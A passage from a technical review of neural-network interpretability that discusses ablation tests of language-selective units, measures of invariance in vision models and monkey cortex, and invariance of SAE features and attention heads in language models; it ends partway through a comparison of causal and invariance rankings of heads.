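Le and Li (2026) argue in *CRANE* that researchers should choose units by their contribution to the output. Their method works backwards from the model's output score, dividing it among the units of each layer according to how much each contributed. A unit's share is called its relevance. CRANE selects units whose relevance is concentrated in occasional extreme values for one language but not for the others. The selection is only a prediction about which units matter, so Le and Li tested it by setting those units to zero.

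They used the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and a multiple-choice test in each of three languages, removing the same number of units with each method. The table gives accuracy in the target language:

| Units set to zero | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| Chosen by LAPE | 45.8% | 34.1% | 38.3% |
| Chosen by CRANE | 34.8% | 33.1% | 22.3% |
| Chosen at random | 42.5% | 31.7% | 36.0% |

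Ablating LAPE's units made almost no difference, and ablating random units did more damage in all three languages. Le and Li also calculate a score from 0 to 1 that is high when an ablation greatly reduces performance in the target language and reduces it much less in the others. LAPE scored below 0.04 in every language, while CRANE scored 0.33 for English and 0.47 for Vietnamese.

The evidence for CRANE is weaker than the evidence against LAPE. For Chinese, CRANE scored 0.08 and random selection scored 0.15, although Le and Li write that CRANE consistently beats random selection. Removing the units CRANE selected for Vietnamese lowered performance by 14.9 points in Vietnamese, but also by 10.6 points in English.

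*Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) cites LAPE's near-zero scores as evidence that a unit's preference for a language does not make it necessary. The general point is correct, but LAPE's units do have modest, fairly language-specific effects. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) tested LAPE again on Llama-3.1-8B, replacing each unit's activation with its average over the other languages. Accuracy on a reading test fell by 2.75 points in the target language and 0.07 in the others. On a mathematics test, it fell by 6.96 and 0.88 points, respectively.

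One reason for the difference may be that the older model, LLaMA-2, had less accuracy to lose. It answered 37% of the Vietnamese questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. Llama-3.1-8B scored 47% on the same kind of test, averaged over seven languages.

Ablating LAPE's English units did no measurable damage in the new tests either, partly because LAPE had missed the right units. It counts only how often an activation is above zero, so it misses a unit whose activations are always negative but clearly different for English. Comparing the full range of activations revealed many such units, and ablating the English units found this way did damage the model's English. As a control, the researchers moved random units just as far from their usual activations, which had only about 1% of the effect. The poor result for English therefore reflects LAPE's limits as a measure of selectivity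 as much as the link between selectivity and function.

LAPE also measures only one of the two numbers that each unit in a Llama model multiplies to produce its output. When the researchers applied LAPE to the product instead, it became much worse at finding units with language-specific effects, because the product is positive about half the time in every language.

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, found that the effect of ablating language-selective units depends on how the units are ranked. When they ranked units by estimated effect on the loss, ablating the Chinese units hurt Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, but ablating the English units hurt English significantly more than Chinese in only five. When they ranked units by how much more strongly they activated for one language than the other, ablation had the expected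 effect of hurting the units' own language more in seven of nine models for each language.

So units chosen by their activations often pass a causal test. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) gives another example, from an audio model. Ablating 26 units selective for classical music and jazz affected how well the model classified those genres, while ablating random units had no effect.

### What a claim about function needs

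To show that a network uses a dog-selective unit to recognise dogs, a researcher has to change the unit's activation and measure the effect on dogs separately from the effect on other classes. The researcher also needs to run comparable ablations on other units, since removing almost any unit may do some harm. If ablating the unit changes nothing, other units may be doing the same job, so the researcher should then ablate all the units with the same preference together or remove the direction they share.

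Researchers should also choose units on one set of inputs and test them on another. In one of the models Wu and colleagues examined, the units most selective for particular concepts had a d′ of about 6 on the inputs used to choose them, but about 2 on new inputs. Several scored no higher than units chosen for made-up concepts.

Even if a unit is necessary for a concept, activating it may not be enough to produce that concept. When Wu and colleagues forced the most selective single units to stay active, the models' output got worse but did not turn to the concept. Adding a direction spread over many units did shift the output towards it. For example, adding a "Paris" direction turned a neutral story towards the Eiffel Tower.

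Finally, the claim should name the behaviour that the unit affects. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, Tang and colleagues found that removing a language's LAPE units made the model worse at predicting text in that language, while Le and Li found that removing them caused almost no change in its multiple-choice answers. If both results are right, the units matter for predicting text in a language but contribute little to answering these multiple-choice questions.

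## Invariance and how it is measured

Invariance, a response that stays the same when a nuisance variable changes, has an exact definition. A component with response f is invariant to a set of transformations G if

f(gx) = f(x)

for every input x and every transformation g in G. If x is a photograph and G contains all rotations of up to 15 degrees, the unit must give the same number for the photograph and for every rotated copy. The same unit may fail at 30 degrees, and its response to rotation says nothing about its response to lighting. A claim of invariance therefore has to name both the nuisance variable and the range, as in "invariant to rotation of up to 15 degrees".

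### Equivariance, tolerance and robustness

A component is equivariant if its response changes predictably when the input changes, so that f(gx) = g′f(x), where g transforms the input and g′ transforms the response. Invariance is the special case in which g′ leaves the response unchanged. When a dog moves to the right in a photograph, the pattern of activations in a convolutional layer also moves to the right. The layer is equivariant to shifts, but its individual activations are not invariant, because the dog has moved out of one unit's patch of the image and into another's. The layer can still carry the dog's position, which a shift-invariant layer would discard.

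The definition of equivariance alone excludes very little. Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, point out that some g′ must exist whenever the activations determine the image, which is approximately true of convolutional networks. That g′ could reconstruct the image from the activations, transform it, and run it through the network again. An informative claim of equivariance must therefore add that g′ is simple, such as a shift or a linear map.

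In this section, a unit is tolerant if its responses to different objects stay in the same order when the size of those responses changes. Suppose a unit's response is 10 to a dog, 5 to a car and 0 to a cup in the centre of an image, and 2, 1 and 0 to the same objects at the edge. Its response to the dog falls by 80%, so it is not invariant to position, but it is tolerant because it still responds most to the dog and least to the cup.

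A tolerant unit that prefers dogs to cars can still respond more to a car in the centre than to a dog at the edge, so its response alone is ambiguous. A group of such units can resolve the ambiguity. In *What Response Properties Do Individual Neurons Need to Underlie Position and Clutter*, Li, Cox and colleagues (2009) recorded 68 neurons in the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys, the last stage of the brain's main pathway for recognising objects. Linear classifiers could use these responses to determine whether a given shape was present at any of three positions, even with other shapes in view. In simulated populations, this ability depended on each neuron keeping the same order of preference among shapes across positions, but the size of its responses could change. Neurons whose responses did not vary with position at all could make performance worse, because the population then lacked information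 about which object was where.

A subspace can also be invariant when no single unit is. If one unit's activation is texture plus contrast and another's is contrast alone, both change with contrast, but their difference does not. *Emergence of a contrast-invariant representation of naturalistic texture in macaque visual cortex* reports something similar in V4, an earlier stage of the same pathway. At most recording sites, a change in contrast could cancel the effect of texture. A linear classifier could still distinguish low-contrast textures from high-contrast noise after the direction that tracked contrast was removed.

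In *Is Robustness To Transformations Driven by Invariant Neural Representations?* (2020), Zaidi, Boix and colleagues call a network robust if its accuracy does not fall on transformed images. A network could be robust without any invariant units, because robustness concerns only its final answer. For example, it could use some units for sharp images and others for blurred ones.

To test whether image classifiers learn to ignore a transformation in general, Zaidi and colleagues trained them on transformed pictures of some categories and only ordinary pictures of the rest. A classifier that had learned to ignore blur, for example, should also recognise blurred pictures of categories it had never seen blurred. When only a few categories were transformed in training, the classifiers mostly gave transformed pictures of other categories the labels of those few. They were almost perfect on the categories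 they had seen transformed, partly because the transformation itself helped predict the label. If only one person's face is blurred in training, any blurred face can be labelled as that person.

Training on more transformed categories improved accuracy a great deal for blurring and other local changes, but by only a few percentage points for rotation. Invariance should produce high accuracy on the remaining categories, so poor accuracy there is good evidence against it. High accuracy is weaker evidence for invariance because it could have other causes, so Zaidi and colleagues also measured the units directly.

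### The constant-unit problem

A unit with a constant output, such as a dead unit stuck at zero, satisfies f(gx) = f(x) for every transformation. Even a unit that detects dogs well is trivially invariant on pictures of cars, because it stays inactive whichever way the car is facing. If a researcher averaged the change in activation over all units and images, constant units would get the best scores, even though they are the least useful.

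A useful measure of invariance therefore has to include some check that the unit responds to something. Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, did this by fixing how often each unit fires:

1. Set a threshold for each unit so that it fires, meaning that its activation exceeds the threshold, on 1% of random inputs. This is the global firing rate, G. Some units signal a feature with low values, so the sign may need reversing first.
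2. Find inputs that activate the unit almost as strongly as possible.
3. Transform each of these inputs by a limited amount.
4. Calculate the share of transformed inputs on which the unit still fires. This is the local firing rate, L.
5. Divide L by G to get the invariance score.

With G at 1%, a unit that fires on every transformed input scores 100, and a unit that fires on transformed inputs as often as on random ones scores 1. A constant unit fires on either every input or none, depending on its threshold, so its G cannot be set to 1%. If it fires on every input, both firing rates are 1 and its score is 1.

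Goodfellow and colleagues took their transformations from synthetic stripes and from natural videos in which the camera or object moved. They used a patch of one video frame as the original input and the same patch up to five frames earlier or later as the transformed version. They tested two kinds of network common at the time. In one, a convolutional deep belief network with built-in pooling, the score for rotation in depth rose from 10.7 in the first layer to 19.3 in the second.

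That is an increase of 80%, but a score of 19.3 means that the units fired on only about 19% of the transformed patches, all of which were within a twelfth of a second of a preferred patch. Part of the increase may come from the larger area that each second-layer unit covers (31 by 31 pixels, against 11 by 11), since the same movement is smaller relative to that area.

Stacked autoencoders, which are trained layer by layer to reproduce their input, had no built-in pooling and gained much less from depth. Deeper ones were more invariant to rotation but slightly less invariant to shifts, so a single invariance score would have hidden the decline in shift invariance.

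The threshold is the weakest part of the method. Quiroga and colleagues object that the choice of 1% is unjustified, and Zaidi and colleagues object that the score leaves out the unit's responses to the other 99% of images. The score also doesn't reflect changes in activation above the threshold. If the threshold is 1, a unit whose activation falls from 10 to 1.1 counts as perfectly invariant.

Zaidi and colleagues use a graded index instead. For each image that activates a unit, whether in its original or its transformed version, they calculate

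h = 1 − |f(gx) − f(x)| / (f(gx) + f(x))

and average the results. A unit whose activation halves gets 0.67. They chose the cut-off for "active" by ablation: keeping only the active units had to preserve the network's accuracy, and removing them had to reduce it to chance. This excludes silent units, but a unit that always gives 3 would count as active on every image and score a perfect 1. The index works only because real units in these networks turned out to be active on few images.

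### Comparing two sources of variance

Quiroga and colleagues avoid thresholds by comparing how much a unit's activation varies across transformations with how much it varies across images. They record the activation for every combination of image and transformation. The transformation variance is the variance across versions of one image, averaged over the images. The sample variance is the variance across images under one transformation, averaged over the transformations. Their measure is the transformation variance divided by the sample variance. It is 0 for a perfectly invariant unit and about 1 for a unit whose activation varies as much with the transformation as with the image.

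The table applies this to three invented units. Each cell gives a unit's activations with the object on the left, in the centre and on the right. Unit Q is the tolerant unit described earlier.

| | Unit P | Unit Q | Unit R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 8, 9, 10 | 2, 10, 2 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Car | 2, 3, 4 | 1, 5, 1 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Cup | 2, 3, 4 | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Transformation variance | 1 | 8.9 | 0 |
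| Sample variance | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Ratio | 0.08 | 0.99 | 0/0 |

For unit P, the activations for each object have a variance of 1, and the activations at each position (for example, 8, 2 and 2 on the left) have a variance of 12. The ratio is 1/12, so the unit is close to invariant. For the constant unit R, the ratio is undefined. Quiroga and colleagues set it to 1 in such cases so that dead units don't appear invariant, a choice they describe as a compromise.

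Unit Q has a ratio of almost 1, although it prefers dogs to cars and cars to cups at every position. The ratio measures invariance and is not designed to detect tolerance.

The score also depends on which images the researcher includes. Without the dog, unit P gives the same activations for both remaining objects, so the sample variance is zero and the ratio rises from 0.08 to infinity, even though the unit itself hasn't changed. Like selectivity, this kind of invariance score is only meaningful together with the set of test images.

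### Building a response that is both selective and invariant

A network can make a unit both selective and invariant by alternating two operations. *How Does the Brain Solve Visual Object Recognition?* (DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust, 2012) traces the idea to Hubel and Wiesel's 1962 account of the visual cortex. In that account, simple cells combine their inputs in an AND-like way, responding only when several inputs are active together, which makes them selective for an edge at one orientation and position. Complex cells combine simple cells in an OR-like way, responding when any of several simple cells with the same preferred orientation is active.

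A row of four pixels, each 0 or 1, is enough to show how this works. Suppose a network should detect two neighbouring bright pixels anywhere in the row. Three AND-like units each check one pair:

a₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

a₂ = max(0, x₂ + x₃ − 1)

a₃ = max(0, x₃ + x₄ − 1)

An OR-like unit then takes the largest of the three. It gives 1 for the rows 1100, 0110 and 0011, and 0 for 1010, 1001 and 0101, so it is selective for neighbouring pixels and invariant to their position. The AND-like units are equivariant, so moving the pair one step right moves the activity from a₁ to a₂.

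The order of the operations matters. If the network first took the maximum over all four pixels, 1100 and 1010 would both become 1, and no later layer could distinguish them.

Convolutional networks do the same thing on a larger scale when they apply one filter at many positions and pool the results. Training can also produce this structure for other nuisance variables. For example, Olah and colleagues traced the pose-invariant dog head unit in InceptionV1 back to separate units for left-facing and right-facing heads.

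Pooling makes a network invariant only to the variations it pools over. Designers can easily list every position in an image, but Goodfellow and colleagues note that it is not obvious how to build in invariance to large rotations in depth or complex changes in lighting. The brain may learn what to pool from timing, because images that reach the eye in quick succession usually show the same object. DiCarlo and colleagues cite experiments that changed what monkeys saw in quick succession at different positions and sizes. This quickly altered the tolerance of the monkeys' inferotemporal neurons.

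### Whether selective neurons are less tolerant

Zoccolan, Kouh and colleagues (2007), in *Trade-Off between Object Selectivity and Tolerance in Monkey Inferotemporal Cortex*, found that the more selective neurons at the end of the pathway tended to be less tolerant. This is the opposite of what one might expect if the brain builds selectivity and tolerance in alternation. The researchers showed 213 pictures to two monkeys while recording 94 neurons, and scored each neuron's selectivity from 0 (equal responses to every picture) to 1 (a response to only one). To test tolerance, they changed the position, size or contrast of an object that excited the neuron strongly, or added a second object beside it.

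More selective neurons lost more of their response under all four changes, and the correlations between selectivity and tolerance ranged from −0.30 to −0.46. The area over which a neuron responded was, on average, more than twice as wide for neurons with selectivity scores of 0.05 to 0.35 as for those with scores of 0.64 to 0.94. Adding a second object hardly affected the least selective neurons but strongly suppressed the most selective ones.

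Zoccolan and colleagues explain this by AND-like tuning. The more inputs a neuron requires, the fewer objects satisfy it, and the more ways a transformation can spoil the match. If each input independently has a 90% chance of surviving a change in size, a neuron that needs two inputs keeps both 81% of the time, while one that needs ten keeps them all only 35% of the time. Their simulations showed the same trade-off even in a model that included OR-like pooling.

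Zhivago and Arun (2016), in *Selective IT neurons are selective along many dimensions*, obtained both answers from the same 99 neurons. They used eight silhouettes, such as a camel and a jug, at several sizes, positions and orientations, and measured two kinds of tolerance:

- Absolute tolerance is high if a neuron's firing rate for a shape stays the same across sizes. It had correlations with selectivity of −0.77 to −0.85 across the three kinds of change.
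- Relative tolerance is high if the neuron ranks the eight shapes similarly at every size, measured by the correlation between its responses at one size and at another. It had correlations with selectivity of +0.33 to +0.55.

More selective neurons changed their firing rates more but kept their preferences better. Zhivago and Arun conclude that neurons differ in how sharply they are tuned to everything, including small changes of shape, and that there is no special trade-off between selectivity and tolerance. In a smaller sample of 28 neurons, those more selective for shapes were also more selective for textures.

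Both correlations are probably exaggerated. A neuron with a high background rate looks less selective and more tolerant in absolute terms, because the background raises its lowest response as well as its highest. When Zhivago and Arun subtracted the background, the negative correlations shrank to between −0.46 and −0.66. Zoccolan and colleagues found almost no change from a similar correction, so the trade-off in absolute tolerance seems to be real. Noise probably inflates the positive correlations, because broadly tuned neurons respond more evenly to the eight shapes and noise can more easily change the order of their responses. Correcting for each neuron's reliability reduced these correlations to between 0.23 and 0.31, though they remained significant.

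The range of the transformation may matter too. Zoccolan and colleagues also compared each neuron's responses to one effective and one ineffective object. Changing position reversed the preference in 15% of tests for the most selective neurons and only 7% for the least selective, which seems to contradict Zhivago and Arun's later result. But Zoccolan and colleagues moved objects across about 12 degrees of the visual field, while Zhivago and Arun moved them by at most 4.5 degrees. An object moved the longer distance can leave the small area to which a selective neuron responds, and when both responses are near zero, mostly noise determines which is larger.

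The appropriate definition depends on the claim. To call one neuron an invariant detector of faces, a researcher must show that it has absolute tolerance, because its firing has to mean the same thing in every image. The simulations by Li and colleagues suggest that relative tolerance is more important for the claim that a population of neurons supports recognition.

### Invariances that nobody thought to test

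All these measurements test only transformations that the researcher has chosen. The four-pixel detector gives the same output when a bright pair is shifted along the row. It also gives 1 for 1111, so it is invariant to adding more bright pixels, but testing shifted pairs would never reveal this.

Larger networks can have far more such unexpected invariances. A unit that computes a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs is unaffected by any change whose weighted total is zero, and these changes span 999 of the 1,000 dimensions. Rotating, resizing or shifting a set of photographs tests very few of them. To find unexpected invariances, researchers have to fix the response and search for different inputs that produce it.

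In *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018), Cadena, Weis and colleagues generated batches of images that all activated a unit strongly while differing from one another as much as possible. Some early units in VGG-19, an image classifier, responded almost equally wherever the light and dark stripes of a pattern fell. Others were insensitive to small local distortions. The search does not need a list of transformations, but a person still has to work out from the images what varies between them.

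Metamers are physically different stimuli that a system cannot tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look like the same yellow. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for a network by adjusting noise until the activations it produced across an entire layer matched those for a natural image or sound. People often could not recognise metamers made from late layers, although the network gave them the same label as the original. Other networks often failed to recognise them too, so many of the invariances were specific to one network.

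A network can also be invariant to changes that should alter its answer. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, used a classifier that can run in reverse, so its final activations determine the image exactly. They combined the class scores from one image with all the remaining activations from another and ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second image but had exactly the class scores of the first. This is the opposite of the better-known adversarial example, in which a change too small for people to notice alters the network's answer.

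A metamer that looks like noise may be unlike any input the network receives in use, so the invariance behind it could be harmless. This argument is weaker for Jacobsen and colleagues' images, which resemble ordinary pictures of the wrong class. Whether an invariance is excessive also depends on the component's purpose. Ignoring extra bright pixels is correct if the four-pixel detector should report at least one neighbouring pair, but a mistake if it should report exactly one.

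## Invariance in language models

No transformation of text preserves meaning as reliably as a 10-degree rotation preserves what a photograph shows. Paraphrases shift the emphasis, translations seldom match exactly, and moving one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. To test whether a component of a language model is invariant to wording, a researcher needs pairs of texts meant to differ only in wording, and any flaw in the pairs affects the result.

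*Invariant Features in Language Models* (Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong, 2026) loosens the definition of invariance. It requires two paraphrases to produce nearly the same activations, rather than exactly the same ones as in f(gx) = f(x), and a text with another meaning to produce clearly different ones. The second condition excludes components that respond the same way to every text. In one example, "What is the official language of France?" and "Which language holds official status in France?" count as paraphrases, while a question about France's currency counts as a change of meaning. Most people would agree with this classification, but they might disagree about whether replacing "inexpensive" with "cheap" changes the meaning.

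### The same sentence in two scripts

Serbian is unusually well suited to testing invariance because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed rule converts one script into the other without changing a word. The two versions share no tokens, so a language model receives entirely different inputs for the same sentence.

Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, used this to test five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The test set had 30 triplets, each containing a sentence, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence. For each text, Karne listed which of 65,536 SAE features were active at the final token, then measured the overlap between lists using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

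| Texts compared | Mean overlap |
|---|---|
| Same sentence, Latin and Cyrillic | 0.58 |
| Sentence and paraphrase, same script | 0.54 |
| Sentence and paraphrase, different scripts | 0.47 |
| Unrelated Serbian sentences, different scripts | 0.28 |
| Unrelated sentences, Serbian and English | 0.19 |

If each text activates 100 SAE features, two texts with an overlap of 0.58 share about 73 of them, and two with an overlap of 0.28 share about 44. Changing the script therefore replaced roughly a quarter of the active features, while changing both the script and the sentence replaced more than half.

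Karne concludes that SAE features depend more on meaning than on spelling, and notes that changing the script altered the lists less than paraphrasing did. This difference (0.58 against 0.54) is small for 30 triplets, and paraphrasing, unlike transliteration, can slightly change the meaning.

The main result is more secure. Overlap across scripts rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest, while overlap between unrelated sentences fell from about 0.42 to 0.21. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) reports an overlap of 0.73 between the two Serbian scripts in a test of the 27-billion-parameter model on 300 sentences, compared with only 0.50 when the language changed to Russian and the script stayed the same.

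### Why shared features need not be invariant

An overlap score compares the sets of SAE features active on two inputs, so it doesn't measure how invariant any single feature is. Suppose every sentence activates ten features, and seven of them stay active when the script changes. In one model, seven in ten features might always stay active, while the rest always turn off. In another, each feature might stay active for 70% of sentences and turn off for the others. Both models have an overlap of about 0.54 (seven shared features out of 13), but only the first has any invariant features.

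The lists also don't record how strongly an SAE feature fires. A feature with an activation of 10 in Latin script and 0.2 in Cyrillic counts as shared, because both values exceed Karne's threshold of 0.1. An SAE feature that is active on every sentence counts as shared in every comparison, which is the same problem that constant units pose. The overlap of 0.28 between unrelated sentences shows that much of the sharing does not depend on a sentence's particular meaning.

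Some of the shared SAE features may respond to punctuation. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined SAE features active in at least four of six languages just before a model gave its answer to a problem. Several fired on the full stop or colon between the reasoning and the answer. Karne read activations only at the final token, which is a punctuation mark in most sentences, so similar features could have contributed to the overlap.

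A measure such as the variance ratio of Quiroga and colleagues could test whether a particular SAE feature is invariant to script, but Karne leaves the search for the most invariant SAE features to future work. Karne also did no ablation or interchange intervention, so the experiment does not show that the model uses the shared SAE features.

### Units selective for one language

*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict Karne. Verma and colleagues used LAPE, Tang and colleagues' score for language-selective units, to list the units and SAE features most selective for each language, first with ordinary text and then with non-Latin scripts converted to Latin letters. The two lists typically overlapped by less than 0.3. Shuffling the words within each sentence changed the lists much less, leaving an overlap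 of about 0.6.

The two studies do not conflict, because Karne counted every active SAE feature, while Verma and colleagues counted only components selective for a language. An SAE feature that fires for rain in every language and script would raise the overlap Karne measured, but Verma and colleagues would not count it. Since script is one of the best clues to a text's language, the quarter of SAE features that changed with the script in Karne's experiment could easily include most of the language-selective ones.

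A unit can also drop off a language's list without changing its own behaviour, because LAPE compares its activity across languages. The conversion did not change the English text, which was already in Latin letters, yet some units were on the English list only when the other languages kept their native scripts. For example, a unit that responds to Latin letters looks selective for English when Hindi is in its own script, but not when Hindi is also in Latin letters.

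The converted texts are also less well matched than the Serbian ones. Serbian readers use both scripts every day, while romanised Japanese and Chinese are much rarer and give the same spelling to words that the native script distinguishes. Verma and colleagues checked whether models understood the converted text by having them translate it into English and scoring the result's similarity to a reference translation. Llama-3-8B scored 0.67 for romanised Russian and 0.75 for Cyrillic, but 0.14 for romanised Japanese and 0.67 for the native script. Poor understanding therefore cannot explain the low overlap for Russian, but it may contribute for Japanese.

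Verma and colleagues describe the separation between scripts as a lasting trait of these models, but the average overlap they report rises with model size, from about 0.11 in Llama-3.2-1B to about 0.25 in Llama-3-8B. Karne found the same trend.

To find out which units affect the output, Verma and colleagues ablated those that stayed on a language's list after a change and, separately, those that dropped off it. In the script experiment, they replaced English activations with the average for Hindi and vice versa. In the word-order experiment, they set activations to zero. They measured the effect with perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. The table gives perplexity after the ablation divided by perplexity before it:

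| Units ablated | Llama-3.2-1B, English | Llama-3.2-1B, Hindi | Llama-3-8B, English | Llama-3-8B, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective in both scripts | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 1.06 |
| Selective in native script only | 1.50 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 7.74 |
| Selective with both word orders | 1.12 | 2.79 | 0.93 | 4.35 |
| Selective with normal order only | 0.96 | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Units selective only in the native script had large effects, while those that stayed selective across scripts had little effect. Verma and colleagues found that the model often abandoned Hindi and continued in English, so the 0.31 does not mean that it got better at Hindi. The word-order experiment gave the opposite pattern for Hindi, where the units that stayed selective had the largest effect.

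Verma and colleagues conclude in one place that more invariant units matter more, and in another that the units tied to script matter most. The second conclusion fits their results better. Shuffling a sentence keeps all its letters but can destroy its meaning, so a unit that stays selective after shuffling may be responding to the script. When they ablated these units, the models began mixing Hindi and Latin letters within single Hindi words. In both experiments, units tied to a script seem to help the model keep writing in it.

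Even this conclusion is tentative. The lists of units overlapped little across scripts and a lot across word orders, so the group with the larger effect in each experiment was probably also the larger group. In a third model, Gemma-2-2B, zeroing random units in the word-order experiment gave ratios from 0.15 to 3.15, which makes a poor baseline. The reported changes also imply an oddly high perplexity for the intact Llama-3.2-1B, about 2,400 on English sentences, when a model of its size would normally score in the tens.

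### How reliably an SAE feature fires

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested SAE features one at a time. Researchers may call a feature the watermelon feature if the passages that activate it most strongly are all about watermelons, even though many other mentions of watermelons don't activate it.

For each SAE feature, Tian and colleagues collected 15 short passages that activated it and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten new ones with the properties the passages shared. They gave the model no description of the SAE feature, because automatically written descriptions were often too broad. The SAE feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. This measure is similar to Goodfellow and colleagues' local firing rate, but a language model supplies the transformed inputs.

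Tian and colleagues compared sensitivity with an automated interpretability score, which is high when another model can use a description of an SAE feature to predict where it fires. They took 10,000 features from a dictionary of about a million, trained on Gemma 2 2B, and 2,061 passed their filters. Most of these had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer.

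To check whether the language model had simply written bad passages, human judges compared passages with an SAE feature's real examples without knowing where each passage came from. Of 62 generated passages that had failed to activate the feature, they rated 79% as indistinguishable from the examples and only one as unrelated. They also rated 83% of real activating passages, included as a control, as indistinguishable.

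Some failures may still come from the test. SAE features failed more often when the relevant word came near the start of a passage, where the model had little context. Tian and colleagues suspect this problem in three of the eight highly interpretable SAE features that had a sensitivity of zero.

The 82 cases are 6% of the highly interpretable SAE features tested, but the rate for the whole dictionary could be quite different. The filters removed SAE features that rarely fire and those that stopped firing when Tian and colleagues shortened their example passages to about 20 tokens. The filters would therefore have excluded an SAE feature that depends on a longer context.

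### Feature absorption

One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption, in which a specific SAE feature takes over part of the work of a general one. *SAEBench* (2025) gives the example of pigs and mammals. Suppose the model represents "mammal" with a direction m and "pig" with a direction p, both of length 1 and at right angles. Its activation for a pig is m + p. The SAE can reproduce this in two ways:

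- It can use a mammal feature and a pig feature, each with an activation of 1, for a total of 2.
- It can point the pig feature along m + p and leave the mammal feature off. One SAE feature then does all the work, with an activation of √2, or about 1.41.

Both reproduce the activation exactly, but SAE training rewards sparsity, so it favours the second. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that when a specific feature implies a general one, more absorption lowers the sparsity penalty without making the reconstruction worse.

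The resulting "mammal" feature fires for dogs, cats and horses but not for pigs. Its strongest examples are all mammals, so it looks interpretable. The gaps can also be hard to predict. An SAE feature for words starting with S might fire on 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5% that other features have absorbed.

Absorption would also help explain why sensitivity is lower in larger dictionaries, which have room for more specific SAE features. Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with about a million. Tian and colleagues found the same decline in seven types of SAE, including one designed to avoid such problems.

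In the pig example, the SAE's dictionary causes the failure. The model's direction m is present for every mammal, including pigs, so an SAE feature can fail to fire on matching texts even when the model has an invariant representation.

### Directions that ignore paraphrase

Dasgupta and colleagues avoid this problem by searching the model's activations directly. They built 1,400 groups of sentences, each with one original, 20 paraphrases and 20 versions with a different meaning. Using half of each group, they measured how far the activations moved from those of the original, and looked for directions v that maximise

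λ(v) = (movement along v when the meaning changes) / (movement along v under paraphrase)

where movement is the average squared distance. This is roughly the variance ratio of Quiroga and colleagues turned upside down, and applied to directions instead of units. The directions with the highest λ span what Dasgupta and colleagues call the invariant subspace.

They then ran interchange interventions on the other half of each group, in nine models. They swapped in either the part of the activation inside the subspace or the part outside it, and measured how much the model's predictions changed with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical:

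| Source of the swapped activation | Inside the subspace | Outside the subspace |
|---|---|---|
| A paraphrase | 0.03–0.05 | 0.12–0.15 |
| A version with a different meaning | 0.34–0.43 | 0.11–0.14 |

The part inside the subspace behaves as an invariant component should. Swapping it between paraphrases hardly changes the predictions, while swapping it between sentences with different meanings changes them a great deal. Swapping the part outside the subspace changes the predictions even between paraphrases, so that part does not behave as if it encoded only wording. Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge that it probably still contains some information about meaning.

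The search used only ten paraphrases per group, which can differ from the original along at most ten independent directions in a space of thousands of dimensions. A direction could therefore score well because none of the ten happened to differ from the original along it. The low values for new paraphrases are good evidence against this explanation. But each group has its own subspace, so the experiment does not identify any direction that is invariant to wording for sentences in general. All the sentences were also synthetic.

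### Heads that cause and heads that ignore format

When a prompt contains a few examples of a task, such as hot → cold and big → small, a language model can often perform the same task on a new word. In earlier work, researchers summed the outputs of a few attention heads to get a vector, called a function vector. Adding this vector to the model's activations on another prompt makes the model perform the task. Because function vectors work in varied contexts, researchers have often treated them as the model's abstract representation of a concept such as "antonym".

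Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested this assumption in two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models. They presented seven concepts, including antonyms, synonyms and past tenses, each in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. They then ranked every attention head in two ways.

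For the causal ranking, the researchers used an interchange intervention. They gave the model corrupted prompts, such as house → cold, eagle → small, clean → ?, in which the examples show no consistent relation. They replaced one head's activation with its average from intact antonym prompts and measured how much the probability of "dirty" rose. They then averaged this effect over all the concepts and formats. The heads with the largest effects make up the function vector.

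The invariance ranking used representational similarity analysis, which involves no intervention. For each head, the researchers measured how similar its outputs were for every pair of prompts. They then correlated these similarities with a table that had 1 for pairs sharing a concept and 0 for all others, regardless of format. To score well, a head must give similar outputs for antonym prompts in English and in multiple choice, and different outputs for antonym and synonym prompts. A head with constant output would not score well, because all its similarities would be equal. The sum of the top-ranked heads' outputs is called a concept vector.

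The table shows how many heads the two rankings have in common:

| Model | Top 5 | Top 20 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 |

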